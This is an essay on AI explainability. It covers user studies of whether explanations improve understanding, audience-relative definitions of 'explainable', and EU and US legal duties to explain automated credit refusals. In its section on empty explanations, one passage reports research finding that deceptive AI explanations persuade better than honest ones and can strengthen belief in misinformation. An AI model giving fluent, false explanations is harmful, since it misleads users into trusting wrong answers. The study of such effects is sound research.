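A simple model of apartment prices is at least easy to put into words, and engineers say the same of formal specifications, which are precise rules about what a robot or other system may do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at what time, such as that a robot must stay out of a certain area for the first 20 seconds. It reviewed 25 papers that described such specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

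They recruited 62 people, including some researchers in the field, and explained the notation and the rules of a simple game of capture the flag. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 sets of rules for the blue team's movements, saying whether the team would always win by following them, could follow them and still lose, or could not follow them at all.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who answered "guaranteed win" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were particularly bad at noticing that a team could follow the rules and still lose. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they also tended to be overconfident.

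Participants saw some of the rules as formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference. The English text was a direct translation of rules that the team had to obey, so the explanation was faithful and free of technical symbols, but people still couldn't use it. Translating each rule into English presumably doesn't help much with the main difficulty, working out what several rules allow in combination.

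### Can specialists read their own tools?

People may misunderstand explanations simply because they lack training. To test this, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists, each using either SHAP or another popular explanation tool. Each participant received a short tutorial, a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and the model's training data, in which the researchers had planted several faults.

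For example, the researchers had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions rise sharply at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. The researchers had also split one kind of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", and only one participant realised that these were the same. Ten of the 11 recognised the problem with using a model from 1994 on current data, but they could probably have done so without any tool.

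Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many were inclined to put the model into use despite suspicious signs, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants were less likely to make this mistake. Some seemed to trust the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

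This study could not show whether the data scientists would have done better without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment with the same lead author, included a control group to test this. In it, 119 people with experience of machine learning answered the same questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had explanations as fixed charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those who had none, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate.

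The researchers think that the charts encouraged people to stop at the first plausible answer. They had hoped that people would think harder with interactive tools, which let them change the inputs and watch the output. But people who used these tools also gave inaccurate answers, and found the work more tiring. Those who answered accurately tended to be sceptical and have low confidence. Previous experience with machine learning did not prevent inaccurate answers.

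These participants were all specialists, and a sentence in plain English is much easier to read than a chart of Shapley values. But people who aren't data scientists also tend to stop at a plausible answer, and a plain sentence gives them even less to check.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If people treat an explanation mainly as a sign that somebody has thought about the matter, its content may hardly affect their trust. A well-known experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests this. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason at all.

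In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with an app that seemed to recommend meals. They asked 30 people to choose a diet plan for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations. Ten received real ones, for example that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her minimum calorie intake. The other ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

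| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT, so the small differences in the table are not meaningful. The difference between an empty explanation and none is harder to dismiss. Eight people felt they had understood an algorithm they had learned nothing about. There was no algorithm, because the researchers had written the recommendations in advance.

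Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In an image recognition experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with bogus explanations that were meant to sound plausible. These results may differ from the meal app's because people can look at a picture, or form their own opinion of a song, and compare it with the explanation. The app's users had nothing to compare the explanation with, and the applicant is in much the same position when the bank tells her why it refused her.

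An explanation can also lower trust in a system that deserves it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies software that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, so a full and faithful explanation is available. People who received the full explanation trusted the system less than people who received none. A contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the system did one thing rather than another, produced more trust than the full one, even though participants did not consistently prefer it. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

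Language models can write a fluent, non-technical explanation for any answer, including a false one, so it is important to distinguish trust from understanding. According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), such explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people, especially novices, to trust incorrect information. It also cites evidence that explanations of AI decisions do little to improve novices' performance.

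These results show what people believe, but very little about whether they understand the model. A chatbot that gave a student the wrong year for a treaty could easily write a paragraph that convinced her the year was right. She would be more satisfied and trusting than before, but would know no more about why the model had chosen that year. An experimenter who measured only satisfaction and trust would record the explanation as a success.

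### When explanations helped

Some explanations improved measured understanding. The clearest case is the visible two-feature model of apartment prices, whose output people predicted better than that of any other version. They had two numbers to remember and had seen the model applied to ten apartments before the test. The visible eight-feature model provided far more information, but in the first two experiments the people who saw it were the worst at predicting its output.

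Directing people's attention to the unusual apartment also helped, even though the warning contained no information about the model and people could have worked out for themselves that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom. A bank could similarly warn its loan officers that the scorecard is unreliable for people who have never borrowed, which would probably be more useful than a longer explanation of how it adds up points.

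Time and practice also seem to matter. In the lending experiment, participants with a moderator explored the explanations for an average of 9.8 minutes, against 3.8 minutes for those online, and their predictions were somewhat closer to the model's. The two groups were recruited differently, so time may not be the only reason. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students on a course about formal specifications, who interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time and logical implications 79 per cent. A few weeks of teaching may give people an understanding that a paragraph can't, but people who have had that teaching can hardly be called non-specialists.

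The evidence on whether presentation improves understanding is mixed. Chromik and colleagues cite work in which interactive explanations improved both self-rated and measured understanding, but interactivity didn't help the practitioners in the 2024 experiment. Chromik writes in *Making SHAP Rap* that adding written reasons to charts has been shown to help people understand them. Martin Schüßler tested highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, and reports in *Explaining artificial intelligence in human-centred terms* (Social Europe, 2020) that it gave participants very limited help in anticipating the system's decisions.

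The successful explanations were mostly short, and they prepared people for a particular task that the researchers then tested. The capture-the-flag experiment showed that plain language alone was not enough.

### What test would settle the matter for one system?

The expert group's definition says that a system "can be explained" to a non-specialist, which means that some explanation would work. One success would prove this, but repeated failures could not disprove it, because someone might still find a better explanation. The claim becomes properly testable when an organisation says which explanation it means, who should understand it, and what they should then be able to do.

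If the bank makes this claim about the letter it sends to refused applicants, it could test it by recruiting adults who resemble its applicants and have no training in AI, and dividing them at random into three groups. One group would read the letter, one would read an empty explanation of the same length, and one would read nothing. Eiband and colleagues recommend including empty explanations to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being offered a reason. Everyone would then answer the same 20 questions about new applicants, which would ask them to predict decisions, say what would change them, and pick out any that looked wrong.

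If the people who read the letter averaged 17 correct answers and the other two groups averaged 12, the bank could say that people had learned something from its letter. If all three groups averaged 12, the readers learned nothing from the letter, even if they all gave it five stars.

The questions would need to be chosen carefully, because people can answer some of them correctly by common sense, without understanding the system. Almost anybody would predict that a person with no debts and a steady job will get a loan, or that a chatbot will name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The test must therefore include cases where the system does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. The apartment with three bathrooms was such a case. People who couldn't see the model's workings underestimated its prediction, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout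 into account.

The scorecard with five features would probably pass such a test if people could keep the table of points in front of them. The statement that a system adds up 300 facts about an applicant would almost certainly fail, because it doesn't help anyone predict a single decision. So would the statement that a chatbot predicts the next word, if the questions were about which dates it will get wrong. Both statements satisfy the weaker reading of the expert group's definition, so an explanation can be free of jargon and still fail a comprehension test.

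Somebody would still have to choose the pass mark. An average of 17 out of 20 could mean that nearly everyone understood most of the letter, or that three-quarters of the readers understood it perfectly and the rest were guessing. The bank should report how many people reached the pass mark as well as the average, and should fix both the mark and the questions before it sees any answers. It would also have to repeat the test after retraining the model, because people who understood the old model might wrongly predict the new one's decisions.

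## Is the non-specialist the right audience?

Many researchers think that a system is explainable only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. Calling a system explainable would then be like calling a house affordable, which means little until we know who wants to buy it. A letter that helps loan applicants understand a bank's decision might be useless to the engineer who has to repair the bank's model.

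Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), who drafted principles of explainable AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist. Jonathon Phillips, quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), said that what is good enough for an engineer could fail with people from other backgrounds. About a month earlier, the European expert group had chosen a single audience, the person not skilled in the art.

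### Five people and one plain account

The bank might explain in plain terms that its network estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from 20 facts about her, based on what happened to earlier borrowers. This explanation is true and free of jargon, but its value depends on who hears it.

The network's developers already know the plain account. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 20 data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One wondered whether five of a model's 60 features might work as well as all of them. Several worried about drift, which happens when the cases a model is used on stop resembling its training data. If applicants now have twice as much debt as earlier borrowers did, the bank's developers need to know how strongly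 the network's output depends on debt, which they can't learn from the plain account.

An auditor wants evidence about many cases. In the financial companies that Bhatt and colleagues describe, internal risk and legal teams review a model before anyone may use it. They check whether its design is sound and whether its predictions come true, and they would like to see how small changes to the inputs affect its output. If another £100 of income moved an applicant's score from 71 to 55, the auditor would have good reason to think the network unstable, which a description of the network's purpose could not reveal.

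Doctors are non-specialists in AI, but a non-technical explanation can be too simple for them. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that experts in precision medicine need far more than a yes-or-no prediction to support a diagnosis. A cardiologist whose program reports probable heart failure may want to know which part of the scan mattered and whether the program is reliable for patients with pacemakers. She would probably prefer the answer in medical terms, which are precise and familiar to her. An explainer who had to avoid all technical language would have to use vaguer ones.

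An accident investigator needs to know what happened on one occasion. Suppose a care robot knocks over an elderly man at night. Its makers can truthfully say that it uses cameras to avoid people, but this only describes what should have happened. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for autonomous systems, say that investigators need details of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions. The robot would have to carry a recorder that logged the time, what its sensors registered, what commands it received and how it moved. Aircraft carry such a recorder, called a "black box", so that accidents can be explained.

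The refused applicant wants to know why she scored 71, whether the bank had her facts right and what she could change. She can't learn any of this from the plain account either. She is the kind of person the expert group had in mind, but an explanation in words she understands can still fail to address what she wants to know.

### Who read explanations in 2019

Bhatt and colleagues also interviewed about 30 people at about 20 organisations about how companies used explanation methods. The most common readers were the engineers and researchers who trained the models, followed by experts in the relevant field, such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight examples the researchers list, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or moderators, and none served the people whom the model assessed. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations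 for the people affected, but a company that used them for a model concerning access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, gave them to engineers.

The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, so some organisations wanted a person to check each one before a user saw it. Companies found it hard to generate counterfactuals that described a realistic change, and some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Some explanations also raised privacy concerns because they might help an outsider recover information from the model.

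The sample was small, and about half of the organisations were academic or non-profit. Most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that works on good practice, so they were presumably more interested in explanation than the average company. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) repeats the finding that explanation methods were not serving outsiders, but its only evidence for this is the same interviews. The interviews took place before chatbots were common, and companies may do things differently now. They do show that a company in 2019 could honestly advertise its explainable AI without having explained anything to a customer.

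### The relational definition

Software researchers have tried to make the audience part of the definition. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable to a target group, about a particular matter, by a particular means. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert, but it has to be able to produce the explanation. This is stricter than the expert group's "can be explained", because an explanation that exists only in theory doesn't count.

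Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed rival definitions with philosophers and psychologists before proposing their own. In slightly simplified form, it is:

An aspect of a system is explainable to a particular audience in a particular context if and only if some explainer can give that audience information that enables them to understand it in that context.

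The table applies this to the bank's network and to the expert group's definition.

| Variable | Value in the applicant's case | What the expert group settled |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system | The bank's network | Any AI system |
| X, the aspect to explain | Why she scored 71 | "Functionality and operations", without saying which |
| A, the addressee | The applicant | A person not skilled in the art |
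| C, the context | At home, with a refusal letter and nobody to ask | Nothing |
| E, the explainer | The loan officer who wrote the letter | Nothing |
| I, the information | The letter | No technical terms |

The expert group specified the addressee of an explanation and limited its vocabulary, but left the other variables vague or open. Chazette and colleagues, unlike the group, explicitly require the addressee to understand.

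The open variables leave much room for disagreement. Chazette and colleagues found nine kinds of aspect in the literature: the system in general, its reasoning, its inner logic, the model's internals, its intentions, its behaviour, its decisions, its performance and its knowledge of the user or the world. They also use a list of five groups with an interest in a system: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers, who decide where to use it. That makes 45 combinations of aspect and audience for a single system, without counting differences in the listener's time pressure or the stakes.

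A chatbot can be both explainable and a black box because the two tests in the Joint Research Centre's glossary differ in what is to be explained (the aspect) and to whom (the addressee).

Even a relational definition has to specify how many people must understand. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four such definitions. One requires an explanation to make any representative of the target group understand, while another requires only that it contribute to the addressee's understanding. A representative is somebody with the group's typical background knowledge and mental abilities. Like the imaginary skilled practitioner used in patent law, this standard prevents one inattentive reader from proving an explanation bad, but somebody has to decide what a typical loan applicant knows.

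Leue and colleagues keep the audience in their definition of explanation and add a goal, such as increasing a user's trust. They also separate the system that explains from the system it explains. In their example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up, and an app on his phone later tells him that the machine was being cleaned. By then, he no longer needs the explanation to get his coffee. A definition that ignores context would treat this explanation the same as a message on the machine itself.

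Leue and colleagues' final definition requires an explanation to consist of provably correct information that measurably contributes to understanding. This would exclude the false and useless explanations that the weaker definitions allow. However, they assume that engineers have a correct model of the system from which to derive explanations. Engineers have such a model for a coffee machine, but for the bank's network the correct model is the network itself, and most of what anyone can prove about a score of 71 is arithmetic. Their two imagined traffic scenarios show that the requirement is desirable, but not that developers of trained models can meet it.

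### How the definitions compare

Official bodies have dealt with the problem of audience in different ways. The definition about "important factors" that the Joint Research Centre quoted from a draft belongs to the international terminology standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), in which the audience is simply "humans". NIST (2021) published the final version of its four principles: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

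| Source | Audience | What someone explains | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | A person not skilled in the art | Functionality and operations | An explanation without technical terms is possible |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A stated audience | How the model functions | The details or reasons make it clear or easy to understand |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Humans | Important factors behind the results | Humans can understand them |
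| NIST | Individual users | Outcomes and processes | Users can understand the explanation, and it correctly reflects the process |
| IEEE draft, described by Winfield and colleagues | Five groups | Causes of an action, decision or behaviour | An assessor finds the features required for a given level |
| Chazette and colleagues | Any stated addressee | Any stated aspect | The addressee understands |
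| Leue and colleagues | A representative of a target group | Any stated matter | Provably correct information measurably helps |

"Humans" is the least helpful way to describe the audience for an explanation, because it doesn't distinguish a statistician from a child. It is also common in research. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) collected definitions of "interpretable", "explainable" and related words, and several of these refer only to a human or an observer. None of the papers it reviewed took account of how policymakers, regulators, philosophers or sociologists use the words. A definition from one field can therefore cause confusion in another, even when both seem to use the same plain English.

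NIST asks that the explanation match the process that produced the output, a condition the expert group left out. Under its principle of knowledge limits, which is also unusual, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The IEEE drafters solve part of the problem by separating transparency from explainability. They define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the recipient, who can be an engineer or investigator. They define explainability more narrowly, as the extent to which "non-expert stakeholders" have access to a system's internal state and decision-making. Like the European expert group, they make a lay audience part of what "explainable" means, but they use "transparency" to cover what specialists need.

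Newer standards give more attention to the variety of audiences. In September 2025, ISO/IEC published technical specification 6254 on how to meet different people's objectives for explanations (ISO/IEC, 2025). It has separate clauses for ten roles, including AI users, developers, auditors and "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects. It also treats the audience's expertise as one property of the need for an explanation, alongside others such as completeness and depth. The specification makes the expert group's single sentence look dated as a guide for engineers, though it doesn't settle which audience should come first.

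### How far does explainability depend on the audience?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that explanation is relative to its audience. They start from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand, and say that the clarity, the details and the reasons all depend completely on the audience. They are surely right about clarity, since a paragraph that is clear to a statistician may baffle an applicant.

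Barredo Arrieta and colleagues go too far when they make the reasons for a decision depend on the audience. If two missed payments lowered the applicant's score, that is true whoever asks. Her bank may sensibly tell her about the payments and an auditor about the training data, but the audience only determines which true statements are worth making. Otherwise, a bank could defend a false explanation by saying that it suited its audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves accept that some things can be measured without considering the audience, such as how many parameters a simplification removes from a model.

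Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe explaining as a process in which people reason about information from a system, using what they already know, until they understand it. On this view, whether an explanation succeeds depends on the chosen audience, and opacity is a matter of degree. They illustrate this with a light switch, an example taken from earlier work. Someone who knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb has a functional understanding, which is enough for reading in bed. An electrician needs a structural understanding of how the switch closes a circuit, and that understanding also applies to many other devices.

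Sokol and Flach also cite the vision scientist David Marr, who said that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers. The structure of feathers makes sense only after one understands aerodynamics. Likewise, an engineer can't work out what the bank's network has learned about borrowers just by reading a printout of it. Technical detail is therefore not always a deeper form of the same explanation, and an applicant isn't necessarily asking for a simplified version of what the engineer wants.

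Changing the audience, however, helps only if there is an explanation to give. A scorecard of 300 engineered features can be explained to specialists but not to laypeople, whereas some questions about a black box can't be answered for any audience. When nobody can say why a network produced 71 from a particular combination of features, replacing the applicant with a professor of statistics doesn't help. Sokol and Flach acknowledge this case when they discuss systems that are too complex for any human to comprehend.

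### The claim of the person affected

Even if every audience has its own needs, their claims to an explanation may not be equal. The developers of the bank's network can run experiments on it. The bank's auditor can demand documents and recommend that the bank stop using it. A doctor can disregard her program's advice. The applicant has none of these powers, and unlike the others she did not choose to work with the system. She bears the result of the decision, so the bank owes her more than a general assurance that somebody understands it.

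She also has information that nobody else has. If one of the missed payments isn't hers, an auditor who studies thousands of cases may never notice, but she will recognise the mistake when the bank tells her which facts mattered. A bank that explains its decisions only to specialists loses this check. An explanation can also help her decide whether to contest the refusal or improve her finances and apply again.

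People often rely on experts to understand things for them, which could be an objection to making the non-specialist the audience. Airline passengers reasonably don't ask how the autopilot works, because engineers and regulators have tested it. But passengers all want the same thing from the autopilot, so a certifier who approves it protects everyone on board. The applicant disagrees with the bank about her own case, and an auditor who has approved the network as a whole hasn't represented her in that dispute. A trained adviser could represent her, as a lawyer does in court, and might understand a more technical explanation. The adviser would still need her to say which facts were wrong, so some of the explanation would have to be in plain words.

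This argument supports the non-specialist as a minimum audience, not the only one. It also supports a different kind of explanation from the one in the expert group's glossary. The applicant has a claim to know why the bank refused her, but a description of the system's "functionality and operations" could satisfy the glossary's definition without telling her that.

The argument also doesn't cover every system. Nobody has a grievance against a neural network that estimates the exchange-correlation energy of a molecule. If chemists can check its results, it would be pointless to reject it because they can't describe its inputs to a layperson. Winfield and colleagues argue more broadly that the public needs a basic understanding of such technologies to debate which ones are acceptable. That is a good reason for documentaries and honest journalism, but it hardly requires a lay explanation of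 each output.

"Non-specialist" also covers people with very different needs. Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. Its manual warns parents that a child may come to believe the bear cares about them. Parents and children also get an interactive visual guide. A parent worried about strangers hacking the cameras and a six-year-old wondering whether the bear is alive need separate explanations, though both are non-specialists. A company that tests its explanation only on adults with degrees could satisfy the expert group's wording and still fail to explain the product to most of the people who live with it.

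### Choosing an easy audience

The relational definition has its own problem, because it lets the bank choose who must understand the explanation and which aspect of the network it covers. If the bank chooses its own data scientists and drift, it can truthfully call its network explainable without being able to tell a single applicant anything useful. Bhatt and colleagues heard from one research scientist that executives strongly promoted explainability, but add that it sometimes became just a checkbox.

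The IEEE draft has the same weakness. A system complies if it reaches level 1, the lowest level above zero, for at least one of the five groups. For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances. A function that answers "why did you just do that?" is required only at level 3. A manufacturer could therefore comply by supplying a manual, even if an investigator could learn nothing after an accident.

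Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and that an assessor should report the result for each group. Their teddy bear reaches level 2 for users, certifiers, investigators and lawyers, but only level 1 for the general public. A parent could see from this report that the bear need not be able to explain its last action. The levels don't measure whether anyone understands the explanations, but reporting them by group prevents the manufacturer from hiding a poor result for one group behind a good result for another.

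The expert group's definition has the advantage of fixing a lay audience, so a developer can't choose to explain a system only to engineers. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* suggests that "explainable" could one day refer to a clear standard of what must be explainable to whom in a given field. But the expert group said too little about which aspects of a system must be explained, so a developer can still choose an easy one, as when a company tells the public that its chatbot predicts the next word. To close both loopholes for the bank's network, a regulator would have to specify, before the bank decides what to explain, that the addressees include the applicant and the aspects include the reason for her refusal.

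## What must be explained to a person affected by an automated decision?

If a bank lets software refuse an applicant, European Union law already requires the bank to give her an explanation, whether or not the software is considered explainable. Lawmakers have adopted part of the non-technical criterion by requiring plain language, but they usually require an explanation of the refusal rather than of the system.

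### The duties in the data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. Article 12 comes closest to a test of explanation in non-technical terms, because it requires organisations to inform people concisely, intelligibly and in clear and plain language.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 determine what the bank has to tell the applicant and when. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets data about her from somewhere else, such as a credit agency, and Article 15 when she asks. In each case the bank has to tell her that it makes automated decisions and what consequences they may have for her. It also has to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

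Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

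Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score of 71 against other evidence. But organisations can't always avoid it by dividing the work between them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

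### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to explanation, only a right to be informed. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision. A bank gives its notices under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so they can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it required no more. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble.

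Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that this reading neglected the word "meaningful". Information has to be meaningful to somebody for some purpose, and one purpose of the GDPR is to let people contest decisions. An applicant who doesn't know why she was refused can say little more than that she disagrees. Selbst and Powles also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because an applicant who fully understood how a model worked could apply it to her own data and see why she was refused.

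That last argument works for the five-feature scorecard, whose table of points explains every decision, but it works badly for the neural network. A short account of the network's purpose doesn't explain the 71, and a full account consists of 12,301 parameters. The distinction between system and decision therefore matters most for black boxes. Selbst and Powles's argument about purpose was stronger, and the CJEU largely adopted it eight years later.

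### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. The refusal was puzzling because, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good.

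She asked how the company had assessed her. According to the law firm Inventa, the company gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrecy. It essentially told her that it had combined certain socio-demographic facts about her, giving each equal weight.

Most people could understand that statement if they knew what "socio-demographic" means. It describes in general how the system works, so it would probably satisfy the weaker reading of the expert group's definition. But an Austrian court held, in a final decision, that the company had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't.

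CK then went to another court in Vienna to have that decision enforced. That court was unsure what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the CJEU. It also asked about verifying the accuracy of such information (CJEU, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, 2025).

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used, and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Just sending her the algorithm won't do, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that describing the steps in the decision-making isn't enough either.

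A bank therefore couldn't satisfy the Court by sending an applicant all 12,100 of its network's multiplications, even though that record would be complete and faithful, or by sending one vague sentence. The Court suggests telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is the idea behind counterfactual explanations. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that she scored 71, needed 80, and would have scored 83 without the two missed payments.

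It is less clear whether this would be enough on its own. The CJEU says only that it could be appropriate, and mainly requires an account of the procedure actually applied. Because of the word "actually", the account must be true, a requirement missing from the expert group's definition. A bank could not defend an explanation based on a model that predicts the network's outputs from features the network doesn't use.

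This requirement is hard to meet with a black box. The network's actual procedure is a long calculation, which the Court does not accept as an explanation. The Court also held that the complexity of the operations does not release a company from its duty to explain. The bank can offer little more than a list of the data it used and how changing them would affect the decision. The judgment leaves open whether the bank could comply fully while using such a network.

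It largely settles the dispute of 2017. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, campaigns for a strong right to explanation. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) points out that the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of specific decisions. The remaining disagreements are about how much the explanation must contain.

### When the explanation is a trade secret

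Austrian law had given Dun & Bradstreet some support. A provision that datenschutz notizen identifies as Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a national provision to exclude access in such cases as a rule.

A company can still claim secrecy, but it must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. For example, an authority might let a bank keep the exact points in its scorecard secret but require it to reveal that late payments counted most. The drawback is that the applicant depends on officials having the time and skill to examine the model, and A&O Shearman expects the judgment to add to the authorities' workload.

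### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. These include many systems used for hiring and assessing creditworthiness, which are listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop or supply a system, from deployers, who use it. If the bank buys its network from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

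Article 13 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 13 of the GDPR, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They also cover the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to leave room for systems that have none.

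Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly, but the European Commission's *Article 86* gives her a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

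Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so the applicant could use it even if a loan officer had made the final decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR entitles somebody to an explanation. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 will probably matter most when a person plays a genuine part in the decision.

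Even then, the wording could allow the bank to explain very little. The bank could explain the system's role by saying that the loan officer gave great weight to a score of 71, which was below the threshold. It is debatable whether "the main elements of the decision" include whatever produced that score. BEUC wants official guidelines that require explanations detailed enough for people to recognise when their rights have been infringed.

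### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, amending Regulation 2026/1744, described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), came into force. The regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the high-risk rules, citing the late preparation of technical standards and national authorities. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

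The amendments did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* says it applies from 2 August 2026. But they did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. So in October 2026 the applicant formally has the right, but it depends on a classification whose rules don't yet apply. Her lawyer could argue that the list in Annex III is enough to identify the bank's system. The bank could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

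The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so on its face the exemption covers Article 86 as well as Article 13. A private bank that installed its network in 2027 and did not change its design might never have to comply with either article, though the GDPR would still apply. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

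### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In 1976, long before neural networks became a concern, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 to require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

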